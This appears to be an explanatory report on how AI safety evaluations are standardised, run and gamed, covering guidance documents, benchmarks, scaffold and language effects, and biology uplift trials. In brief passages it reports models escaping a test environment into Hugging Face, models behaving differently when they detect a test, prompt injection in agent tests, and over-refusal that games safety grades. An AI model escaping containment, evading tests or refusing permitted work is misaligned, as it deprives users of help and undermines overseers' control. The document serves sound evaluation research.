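The document also does not cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret results. It applies to OpenAI's multiple-choice biology questions for GPT-6 Astra. It does not apply to METR's software tasks or the ARC-AGI-3 games, because they test agents, or to Gringras's comparison of what a model tells a patient and a psychiatrist, because it tests propensity. Labs and governments rely heavily on agent and propensity tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The Network refers evaluators to work by NIST, METR and RAND for agents and uplift studies, and intends to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

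The document's most useful rule separates how a tester prompts and configures a model from how the tester scores its answers. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubric and grader for every model. Otherwise a difference between two scores may come from the grading rather than the answers.

How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Testers who want to see how different models respond to one particular prompt must keep the prompt and settings the same. But to find out what each model is capable of, they may need a different prompt for each model, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are weak evidence of what it could do. By this reasoning, ARC Prize's two harnesses are both legitimate, since they serve different purposes.

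The rule does less to resolve the problem of refusals. A tester could count Astra's refused biology questions as successes, count them as failures or leave them out, and still follow the Network's guidance as long as they did the same for every model in the comparison. Two evaluators who both follow the guidance could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of OpenAI's 80% threshold.

A second principle, that test conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical, can also conflict with comparability. A clinic that wants to know whether a chatbot will help its patients should test it with the prompts, follow-up questions and time limits of its own service, but then its results will not be comparable with another clinic's. The third principle, controlling cost, limits how often an evaluator can avoid this conflict by testing both ways. The Network does not rank the three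 principles, so the evaluator has to decide which matters most for the evaluation's purpose.

The Network's guidance is more specific on elicitation. It recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. The tester explores the model's behaviour by hand on two to five items, adjusts prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items, and uses the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score.

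The division makes scores on short tests imprecise. OpenAI's biology test has 60 questions, so at most 18 would remain for the final score. If a model answered 80% of those correctly, the usual 95% margin of error would be roughly 18 percentage points either way, compared with 10 if all 60 counted. A threshold of 80% would then be hard to apply. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more, but it doesn't set a minimum. Evaluators most need a minimum for tests of dangerous capabilities, many of which are short because expert questions are expensive to write.

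When a language model scores the answers in a test, the Network asks evaluators to check the judge against human graders on a representative sample. Gringras's medical judge would have passed this check, because the fault seems to have been in the rubric that both the judge and the physicians used. Evaluators would be most likely to catch such a fault by following the Network's advice to justify their choice of tasks and metrics and compare their test with others of the same property. The Network also warns that automation can narrow a test, because evaluators may start to favour properties that a machine can easily score.

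Many of the remaining recommendations concern what the evaluator should record: the model version, the company that served the model, the number of attempts, how the evaluator combined those attempts into a score, and whether safeguards were on. The serving company matters because providers may compress a model or limit how much text it can read, so the same model can have noticeably different capabilities on two services. Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions. With these records, someone else could work out why two scores for the same model differ.

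The Network also recommends shared software such as Inspect, from AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both include many public benchmarks and handle errors and logging uniformly. Shared software may standardise practice more quickly than written advice, because evaluators who keep its default settings adopt a common protocol without having to agree on one, though they would also adopt any mistakes in those settings.

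### Consensus among experts

Evals-Consensus, a project of researchers and practitioners, has tried to reach agreement outside government. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described it at its launch as a preregistered study using the Delphi method, with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. In a Delphi study, experts typically rate proposals separately, see a summary of the group's answers, then rate the proposals again. Because they don't debate face to face, a famous or forceful participant has less influence. Preregistration lets the organisers commit in advance to how much agreement will count as consensus.

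The list of practices put to the experts drew on a systematic literature review, which *Evaluation Cards* includes as an appendix. Two reviewers took part in each step to limit bias. The review still relied on subjective judgement and favoured highly cited work, so it may under-represent newer or less popular ideas. The reviewers describe their list as a snapshot of what the field considered useful at the time.

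Evals-Consensus published its first guidance in June 2026, after the Delphi study and a public consultation. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). It covers more than the Network's document, which starts from a test that somebody else has built. Maintenance is an important addition because a test can become misleading after release, as OpenAI found with the official grader for SEC-bench Pro.

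Individuals and organisations from several countries have signed a public statement in support of the guidance. Signing is a weaker commitment than a contract or a law, and signatories don't have to publish evidence that they follow the practices. Experts could also volunteer through the project's website, which probably attracted people who already cared about evaluation methods. The experts' agreement is good evidence of what specialists recommend, but not of how much each practice improves the accuracy of results. To measure that, evaluators would need to test the same models with and without each practice.

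Some problems are easier to solve by agreement than others. David Manheim, the project's head of methodology, discussed several in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, including unclear reports, training to the test, and models that change their behaviour when they detect a test. Evaluators could end unclear reporting quite quickly by adopting a common format. Preventing training to the test depends on developers, and agreement alone won't solve the last problem, which will need new methods.

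### Shared tests

A shared test standardises much more than guidance does, because it supplies the questions as well as the procedure. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the first version of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It gives a chat system prompts in twelve hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice. Automated evaluators decide whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

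Most grades depend on how often the system breaks the rules compared with a reference system. This makes them easy to understand, but an unchanged product could get a worse grade if MLCommons adopted a safer reference. A buyer still has to decide which grade is good enough. The first version used single prompts, so it could not detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. It also marked systems down only for harmful answers, and a refusal does not count as one, so a chatbot that told the alprazolam patient only to see a psychiatrist would lose no marks.

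According to PYMNTS, AITE, NIST's new testing programme with hidden test data, will start with large vision language models, which take images as well as text. The programme began after OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and broke into the Hugging Face platform. That incident led to renewed calls for realistic tests that models cannot memorise or manipulate. AITE's hidden data should help with memorisation, but it does little to make tests realistic or to keep models inside the test environment.

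Biological evaluations may need a different arrangement, because publishing their questions could be dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) describes a working group that will validate and develop methods for these evaluations, which currently vary in whether their tasks measure the relevant capabilities. The group will not ask its members for benchmark content, evaluation data or private details of their systems, so it could produce a common method while each lab keeps its own test items. That method could give labs a common way to check that their tests measure what they claim to, though it would not make their scores directly comparable.

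The group also intends to distinguish AI that lowers barriers for people with less expertise from AI that lets capable people do more. OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 follow roughly the same division. An agreed way to tell the two apart would help a regulator judge whether the companies' thresholds correspond.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper addressed to one of the largest machine-learning conferences, argues that scientists have not agreed on what this phrase means in practice. They would need to agree on which evaluations are valid and reliable enough, and provide independent estimates of what those evaluations cost.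 Even a conclusion that no biosecurity evaluation currently has consensus support would help regulators, because they would know not to treat any existing test as authoritative.

Until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duty and show in some other way that it does. An appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

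Many different protocols could have these qualities of a good evaluation. Suppose that OpenAI submitted its biology results for Astra under the Code. It could make both its raw score of 63% and its adjusted score of 90% reproducible by publishing the counting rule and settings. To show internal validity, it would have to explain why its treatment of refusals supports its conclusion. To show external validity, it would need evidence that multiple-choice results are informative about help with real laboratory work. The Code requires the company to make these arguments, which is an improvement on a report that omits them, but it does not specify which score the regulator should use.

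*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) anticipated this gap. It proposed a body of experts, independent of industry, that would regularly publish updated standards for the three qualities now in the Code and for portability, meaning how easily others can run the same evaluation. The body would also approve third-party evaluators and audit the methods of companies, evaluators and the EU's AI Office. It would identify settings in which a standard would not improve safety, which existing guidance rarely does.

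The European Commission has since appointed a scientific panel of independent experts under the Act. According to AI Evaluation Digest, the panel's tasks include setting methods for assessing risk, so it could clarify some of what the phrase "state of the art" leaves open. The panel will have to revise its advice often. If it defines the state of the art too precisely, companies may keep running a test after better ones have appeared.

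At the end of September 2026, President Trump met AI executives and unveiled a voluntary accord signed by leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR reports that the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, but NPR notes that these evaluators have no uniform rules. Companies can therefore differ on what an adequate assessment involves and who counts as independent.

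### Who counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, addresses the second point in its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND, Transluce and a Princeton University group, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. Unlike the guidance from NIST and the Network, which covers how to run a test, AEF-1 covers the position of the evaluator.

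Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently worked for an AI company, used to consult for one or have a job offer pending. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but does not expressly forbid control by one. Bak-Coleman finds the rules lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and says they allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

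Bak-Coleman illustrates the loopholes with an invented case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to set up an evaluation organisation. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, funds the new organisation through his charity. While the man evaluates his sister's company, she offers him a well-paid job there, and he worries that he will lose both the job and any future evaluations if his report is critical.

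The case shows what the rules might permit, but it is not evidence that any member of the Forum has changed a finding. The Forum could close several of the gaps by adding a waiting period after employment, banning job negotiations during an evaluation, and requiring disclosure of donors' investments. However, many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked at the companies that build them, so a long waiting period would exclude some of the best-qualified testers in a field that is already short of them.

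An evaluator's need for future access is harder to address. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using the prospect of later evaluations to influence the current one. Even an evaluator that holds no shares and employs nobody from the industry may still need a lab's permission to test the lab's next model. Better disclosure would reveal this dependence but not remove it. A government could remove it by guaranteeing access for approved evaluators or by selecting the evaluators, but the White House accord leaves companies to find their own.

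### The standards compared

| Standard | Who wrote it | Does it bind? | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | NIST | No; initial public draft of January 2026 | Terms and process for automated benchmark tests | Choice of test items; other kinds of test |
| Best practice, July 2026 | The Network | No | Terms, process, consistent scoring within a comparison, and what to record | Scoring criteria, items, thresholds and interpretation; tests of agents, safeguards, propensity and uplift |
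| Consensus guidance, June 2026 | Evals-Consensus | No; supporters sign a statement | Practices for building, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations | Whether signatories follow them |
| AILuminate, first version | MLCommons | No | Hazard categories, items, protocol, scoring and grades | Which grade is good enough; long conversations; harm from refusals |
| AITE | NIST | No | Test items, which developers cannot see in advance | Models other than vision language models, at the start |
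| AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU | The Act binds; signing the Code is voluntary | Qualities that an evaluation must demonstrate | Which protocols and tools meet the duty |
| White House accord | The US administration and six companies | No | A promise of outside assessment | Uniform rules for the evaluators |
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | No | Minimum conditions for independence | Pressure from future access; some conflicts of interest |

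## How much does a safety result depend on where and how the model is used?

The EU's Code of Practice calls for external validity and the Network for realistic test conditions, but neither gives a figure for how much a score might change with the conditions. Researchers have measured the effects of changing the answer format, scaffold, language and user. Many of these changes make little difference to the average score, but a few change it by more than the gap between competing models, and some make one model look safer and another less safe.

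### Answer format and scaffold

Safety benchmarks usually put a question to a bare model and score its answer, whereas many products pass the question through a scaffold first. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared the two for six models available in February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for false beliefs. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, and a sycophancy test checks whether it gives in to a user's stated opinion. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

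- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools such as a calculator;
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both drops are within the two-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating results as equivalent. With map-reduce, the rate fell to 68.6%, which means one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions in this mix of benchmarks.

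Much of that loss seems to come from the answer format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the map-reduce scaffold rarely passes the answer options to the calls that produce partial answers. Those calls treat the question as open-ended, and the final call must then use their answers to pick an option. Scores on TruthfulQA fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

To check this explanation, Gringras put the answer options back into every sub-question for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. The change recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models in this check, but none of it for Llama 4. The restored text also included an instruction to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery.

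Question format also matters when models are tested without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and included two knowledge tests for comparison.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
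| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format even changed which model ranked first. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models wrote their own answers. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open ones, so the differences between formats reflect the whole protocol, including scoring, and don't show that the models behaved more safely in one format.

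The scaffold in this experiment, which gave every model call the whole question, made little difference within a single answer format. In the multiple-choice format, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. In the open-ended format, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

A buyer who sees only an average score can still miss large changes. Some BBQ passages contain the answer, and for the rest the correct answer is "unknown". The critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contained the answer and raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% on the others. Gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of the drop in the overall figure. Map-reduce also moved models in opposite directions on the same sycophancy questions, lowering Opus's score by 16.8 points and raising Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across models rose by an insignificant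 0.4.

Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The scaffold could still matter to a deployer, because effects that cancel out across models add little to the 0.5%. The estimated reliability of a single combined safety score was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to support a release decision.

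The study did not test scaffolds with web search or document retrieval, and its benchmarks cover everyday failings but not deception or help with weapons. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, although map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points when Opus was excluded from the analysis.

Government testers found a similar mix of large and negligible effects when they measured hacking ability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking challenges, varying one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and neither model gained much from a budget above one million tokens. A higher temperature lowered one model's performance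 but not the other's. Chance also had a large effect. In one set of 79 challenges, there were 45 that one of the models solved on some attempts and failed on others. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts would have been a sensible minimum for these tests.

### Languages and cultures

The hacking tests were part of the third joint testing exercise by the Network's institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the three exercises to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and lists no later one. The institutes ran them mainly to improve their methods, so the scores are only indicative.

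*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual part of the February exercise. Institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). People fluent in each language then judged whether the answers were safe and relevant.

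On average, 14.9% of one model's answers and 26.3% of the other's were unacceptable. Both models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all the languages were within about 10 to 15 points of English. Results also varied by type of harm. For jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

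An automatic judge graded the same answers and disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreements are about as large as the differences in safety results between languages, so an institute that relied on the judge alone could mistake grading errors for real differences in safety. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and suggested legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought its tone and detail encouraged the user.

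In July, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. Seah and colleagues report average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, well below those in the conversational tests. The first model did better in English than in the other languages, but the second did not. Small differences between languages mean little, because the institutes ran each task only once and a different result on three tasks would change a pass rate by about two percentage points.

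Agents could fail a task without doing anything unsafe. They often failed innocent tasks because they couldn't carry them out, which happened in about 30% of cases in English. Translation caused more failures, for example when the task used a translated name but the tool the agent had to search kept the original. Depending on the language, one automatic judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin.

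Newer models seem to have narrowed the language gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, a multilingual test, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rates of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese were within 1% of those in English and other languages with plenty of training text. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used the same dataset to collect 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations in ten languages. It found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the languages with little training text, so a lab cannot assume that its model is safest in English. However, MultiJail has been public for years, and labs may have trained their models to resist such prompts.

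Results for smaller open models are less reassuring. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 translated versions in five other languages. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4%, and a small language model labelled all the answers without a check by native speakers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared four open models across eight languages. Compared with translation alone, also adapting the prompts to local circumstances made attacks more successful against Apertus-8B in every language and less successful against the other three models in most languages.

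Automatic grading can work reasonably well outside English when testers check it. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators graded 3,000 answers. They agreed with GPT-4o as a judge at a kappa of 0.64, which is within the range Gringras found between physicians and a judge on medical answers. Many disagreements were over borderline cases.

Native speakers can also find that a test doesn't suit the place where it is used. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, then judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Vij and colleagues report that some prompts about malicious use were no longer valid tests in that setting. More accurate translation would not have fixed this, because Cantonese speakers in the two places live under different laws.

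### From written answers to laboratory work

The person using a model can affect the result more than the language does, as Bean and colleagues found with patients. Two studies from 2025 allow a similar comparison in biology, where people worry that AI might help novices make dangerous viruses. Written tests suggested that it would. The best model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

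Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could make use of that ability. The 57 participants worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the rest had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone, so participants were not getting the most out of them. The groups were small, everyone knew who had AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

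A laboratory trial with models of the same generation had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, on five tasks that represent the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

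Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

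That interval ends almost exactly where the one from the written tests begins. The written-test ratio counts correct answers, while this one counts working cells, DNA and viruses, which are much closer to the harm that people fear. A forecast based on the written tests would have been far too high. Experts and experienced forecasters did overestimate the effect, predicting that 27.0% of the AI group and 12.0% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

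Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. It gives better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

The participants' records suggest why the models' written scores didn't carry over to lab work. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra practice with AI might not have been enough to improve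 their results.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants were given equipment and materials, worked on separate, partly simplified tasks, and used mid-2025 models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them, so a regulator cannot apply the figure of 1.42 to a system such as GPT-6 Astra. The regulator also cannot assume that Astra's higher scores on written tests translate into laboratory success at any fixed rate.

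### How closely current tests resemble use

Few safety tests involve a laboratory or a user. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only two are designed to find failures that nobody has foreseen. Only 72 benchmarks (34%) list the risks they leave out, so users of the others have to work out the gaps themselves.

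The scoring is also some way from real harm. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, failed to refuse 2.2% of the self-harm requests in one benchmark and 15.2% of the sexual ones, which is about seven times as many. Sexual requests were also more than a hundred times as common in a large collection of real chats, at 5.93% against 0.05%. By the formula, users would therefore get answers to sexual requests about 800 times as often. (The paper's own table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

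The calculation assumes that users' requests are worded like the benchmark's, and it leaves out severity, which matters greatly for self-harm. The result also depends on whose chats are used to estimate how often each kind of request occurs. A crisis line would see far more requests about self-harm than a general chatbot, so the same refusal rate would imply much greater exposure.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks and found that the realism of the test environment affected how safe the agents appeared. Most of the benchmarks run in sandboxes, which are sealed-off test environments, and limit what the agent can do. Many score safety without checking whether the agent also did its job, so an agent that refuses everything would pass.

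They then ran twelve models on four of these benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings match perfectly, was 0.10. It would average about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, so there was no sign of agreement. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and these cover three kinds of risk, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on another. But a company that wanted to call its agent the safest could probably find a benchmark to support the claim.

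Safety results can also depend on how long the model is used. Li and colleagues cite work in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the model had to process more than 100,000 tokens of text. They also describe agents that lost a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting", when the software summarised a long history to save space. This happened without an attacker, and a test that ended after a few exchanges would not have revealed it.

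### What a shared protocol can cover

A common protocol could include many of these conditions. Evaluators could run each item in both formats, repeat it five times, add long histories and use a few standard scaffolds. They could have native speakers rewrite the prompts and check the judge in each language. One institute can do all of this for everyone, and most deployers couldn't afford to do it alone.

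The number of combinations limits how many an evaluation can cover. Gringras planned 62,808 runs to cover six models, four configurations and one language. Using both formats and ten languages would take about 1.26 million runs, and repeating each one five times would take more than six million. Testing one condition at a time would take fewer runs, but it would miss cases like the sycophancy results for Opus and Llama 4, where the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. A shared protocol will have to test a sample of the combinations, which may not include the one a deployer uses.

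Some conditions that affect a safety result are specific to each deployer. Scaffolds of the same type can contain different instructions, and small differences in wording can matter. When Gringras told models to check their answers aggressively for bias, accuracy on 300 BBQ questions fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, with no change in the number of calls. A deployer can check its own logs to see whether its scaffold drops part of a question, as map-reduce dropped the answer options. It can also see what its users ask for, which mistakes they notice and whether they act on the answers. A national institute can estimate these things, but it would be guessing about any particular clinic or school.

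Deployers cannot easily observe rare and severe harms. A clinic could not learn whether its chatbot helps people make a virus, because it would never see enough attempts and could not let one continue. That evidence has to come from shared trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, which ran for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Six weeks into that trial, OpenAI released GPT-5, and the researchers added it to the models participants could use.

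## What happens to a test, and to local assessment, once the test is the standard?

In most of these studies, companies gained nothing if their models scored well. But a good score on a standard test may win customers or satisfy a regulator, so developers have a reason to prepare for the test. Everyone who uses the test also depends on the same items, grader and software.

### Training to the test

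In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. People usually shorten Goodhart's law to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Donald Campbell, a psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a similar view in the same decade. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

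Campbell's point about distortion matters a great deal for safety. Suppose a buyer requires the top grade in a benchmark that, like the first version of AILuminate, penalises harmful answers but not refusals. A developer could raise its chatbot's grade by training it to refuse more medical questions. The grade would become a worse guide to safety, as Goodhart's law predicts, and the patient running out of alprazolam would also get worse advice than before the buyer set the requirement.

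Scores can lose their meaning without anyone cheating, because models learn from public web pages that may contain the test and its answers. OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. The set measures coding rather than safety, but OpenAI tracks progress on such tasks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing the set in August 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems and filtered out the faulty ones.

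OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct fixes. One such test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

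OpenAI checked only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. A score above 83.6% would depend on passing faulty tests, which is easier for a model that has seen the answers.

OpenAI found that models had seen some of the test's problems during training. It had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or specific details for some problems. Google's model recited one problem and its fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit doesn't show how much this exposure raised any model's score.

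OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that one too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Even if the best model passed every sound task, at least about 8 percentage points of its score by the first review's count, or 14 by the second's, must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

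OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, so a regulator that had written the benchmark into a rule on OpenAI's advice would have had to amend the rule within the year. OpenAI could drop the benchmark quickly because its use was voluntary, but voluntary use also lets a company choose when to stop reporting a test of its own models.

### Hidden items, rotation and expiry dates

OpenAI recommends password-protecting test files and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers filter the files out of training data. It also wants more tests that experts write privately. Hiding test items makes memorisation much harder, but it also makes faults harder to find, because only the owner can check the problems one by one, as outside engineers can with a public benchmark. The items may not stay hidden for long, because a tester who runs them on a company's servers reveals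 them to the company unless the contract or the technical set-up prevents it.

Rotation, in which testers regularly replace the items, limits the damage when items leak. New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers need to keep some old items in each new set to tell a change in the model from a change in the test. Rotation also takes a lot of work, because testers have to check every new set. Three engineers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and that was not enough to make the benchmark sound.

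Some benchmark developers, though probably not many, plan for their tests to lose validity once published. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. One estimates an expiry date for every dataset he publishes, because he believes a prompt is valid only until he shares it. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. They cited cost and weak incentives, and one had never learned whether anybody used his benchmark.

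An expiry date forces a decision that people would otherwise put off, but setting one means guessing how fast models will improve. A two-year expiry date on SWE-bench Pro would have been far too late. A standard could add conditions that trigger an earlier review, such as scores close to the maximum, signs of memorisation or a certain share of faulty items. Li and colleagues call for academics and companies to agree on such conditions.

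These remedies work better together. A testing body could keep its current items hidden, replace them on a schedule and publish each set after replacing it. Outsiders could then find faults in the old items and check whether past scores deserved people's trust. The body could not publish questions about weapons, so approved reviewers would have to examine those in private.

### What a machine can grade

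The faults in SWE-bench also show that automatic grading can reject correct work. Its tests failed correct fixes over the name of a function, which an engineer would not have done. A standard test has to give the same result in many places at a reasonable cost, which favours answers that software can check. If developers then work towards the score, properties that are harder to grade get less attention.

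Safety has many such properties. A developer working on mental health told Li and colleagues in an interview that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. His team held group discussions with the experts and had them label the data several times. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels. Benchmark builders often deal with disagreement by dropping borderline items, which makes the grading more reliable but removes cases in which users may most need good judgement.

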